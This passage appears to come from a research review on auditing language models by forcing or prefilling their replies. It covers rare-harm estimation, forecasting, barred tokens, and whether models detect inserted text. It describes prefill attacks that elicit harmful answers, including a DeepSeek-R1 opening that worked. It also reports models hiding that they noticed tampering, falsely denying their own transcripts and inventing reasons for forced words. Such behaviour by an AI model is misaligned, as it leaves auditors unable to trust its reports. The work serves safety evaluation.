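Angell and colleagues' results support the view that rare behaviour is easy to overlook. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 requests. Within 10,000 samples per request, 74.0 percent of the requests had produced at least one. With that many samples, however, even rare mistakes by the judge model matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one false hit. The same judge flagged at least one reply from Olmo 3 7B for only 17.9 percent of requests, so its error rate was probably below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's replies. They also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several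 orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to another.

Importance sampling becomes unstable when the altered model differs from the original at every token. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that small differences at each step can accumulate over a long output. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5 percent in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of more than 17,000, and a few samples can dominate the average. If the auditor forces only the opening, the same model writes everything after it, so the probabilities of those later tokens cancel out of the weight.

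### Rare inputs and forecasts

How often a behaviour appears across many inputs is a different question. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice. They measured these probabilities by running each model on over four billion inputs, chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

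One group of methods searches for inputs that produce a given token and corrects for the search, as in importance sampling. Another group extrapolates from activations. The best extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into over four billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and searching worked better overall. But the models had only one to four layers, and each output was a single token.

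*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searches often find nothing for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero, while recombining activations tends to give estimates that are too high. The paper's method divides a rare event into stages. If one case in ten passes each of five stages, the final probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but passing each stage is common enough to measure. This method did better than recombination on two of three small models when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it errs on the high side, so the choice of method depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse.

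Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with larger models and whole answers. For each query, they measure the probability that the model shows a certain behaviour, then forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. They assume that

−log(−log p) = c + d × log n

where p is the highest probability to expect among n queries, and c and d come from the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The formula then predicts about one in 460 among 10,000 queries and one in 60 among 100,000. Their forecasts of the highest probability for specific harmful outputs were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They tested sets up to a thousand times larger than the original, and assumed that later queries would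 be of the same kind.

Jones and colleagues also compare ways of measuring the probability for a single query. The probability of one exact sentence takes little compute but misses other wordings. The probability of a key word, given all the words before it in the answer, is higher and takes just as little compute, but it is only relevant if users can prefill the reply. Sampling many replies comes closest to what users will see, but takes the most compute. A forced answer corresponds to the key-word measurement, so it can score high even when the model is very unlikely to give that answer without forcing.

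### How barred tokens affect prose and code

A forced token can also make a model perform worse than usual. Kamijo and colleagues measured this by barring a model's top candidate at the start of every word. They took the school mathematics problems that each model normally solved and counted how many it still solved:

| Model | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 90% |
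| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 16% |

Larger models generally did better. The assistant version of Qwen2.5 32B still solved 93 percent of its problems, and 74 percent when the top eight candidates were barred.

In ordinary prose, a model can often replace a barred word with a synonym or rearrange the sentence. It can't do this in program code, where a keyword like "return" has no synonym, and every model's score on a test of short Python programs fell to almost zero. Scores on multiple-choice tests also fell, because the answer is a single letter that counts as the start of a word, so barring the top candidate removed the answer.

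These failures do not show that the models lacked the knowledge. Kamijo and colleagues looked at 64 problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved normally but failed with barred tokens. The failures were seldom single arithmetic mistakes. More often the model never reached a final answer, or it repeated itself until it ran out of space, as when it kept halving 60 and then 30 in a problem about an average. A wrong answer under forcing is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, though a correct answer is good evidence that it can. Forcing one opening is much milder than barring a token at every word, and it left a small Qwen model about as accurate as before.

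### Whether models notice

Forced text can look out of place, which may affect how the model continues. In the experiment with harmless preferences, Wang and colleagues asked each model afterwards whether someone had inserted part of its output. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly reported 9 to 35 percent of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never reported one when nothing had been inserted. When asked in the most effective way, it detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning.

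Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the inserted text was the start of the reply, Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but still went along with it in 28 percent of cases. In another 12 percent, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. Writing style mainly affected detection, while conflict with the model's preference mainly affected resistance. In a separate test with altered conversations, most models almost never mentioned the change when only asked to continue. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a model's silence that it didn't notice the forcing.

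A model's denial that it wrote something is also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful programming transcripts, along with those from other models. Opus 4.5 sometimes based its answer on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text. An auditor who uses prefills should remove such traces and ask the same question about unaltered replies.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) examined how models judge whether they intended a reply. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word. When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically called it an accident. When Lindsey added a representation of the forced word to the activations for the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional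 and made up a reason for it. Adding the representation after the forced word did not have this effect.

The model's judgement therefore depends partly on its activations before the forced word, so a denial is some evidence. The explanation is much weaker evidence, because the model gave a reason for a choice it never made.

For harmful replies, models may rely on a simpler cue. Nguyen and colleagues asked ten open-weight models the same question as Lindsey, and on average the models claimed to have intended 25.3 percent of the forced replies. When the researchers removed the part of the activations most closely tied to refusals, six of the models became about as likely to claim to have intended a forced reply as an unforced one. The models had apparently denied intending the forced replies largely because those replies resembled something to refuse. A forced answer about a battlefield or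 a holiday would lack that cue.

The source of the forced text may also matter. In tests of whether models would resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing, *Thought Branches* (2025) compared sentences inserted from outside into a model's reasoning with sentences the model produced when researchers resampled that step. The outside sentences had effects close to zero, and the models often ignored them or quickly wrote something that replaced them. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. This may help explain why "Okay, the user is asking" worked so well on DeepSeek-R1, which often begins its reasoning with those words. Auditors can likewise sample many replies and force an opening that the model wrote in one of them. That opening will disturb the model less, and the auditor will already know roughly how likely the model is to write it without being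 forced.
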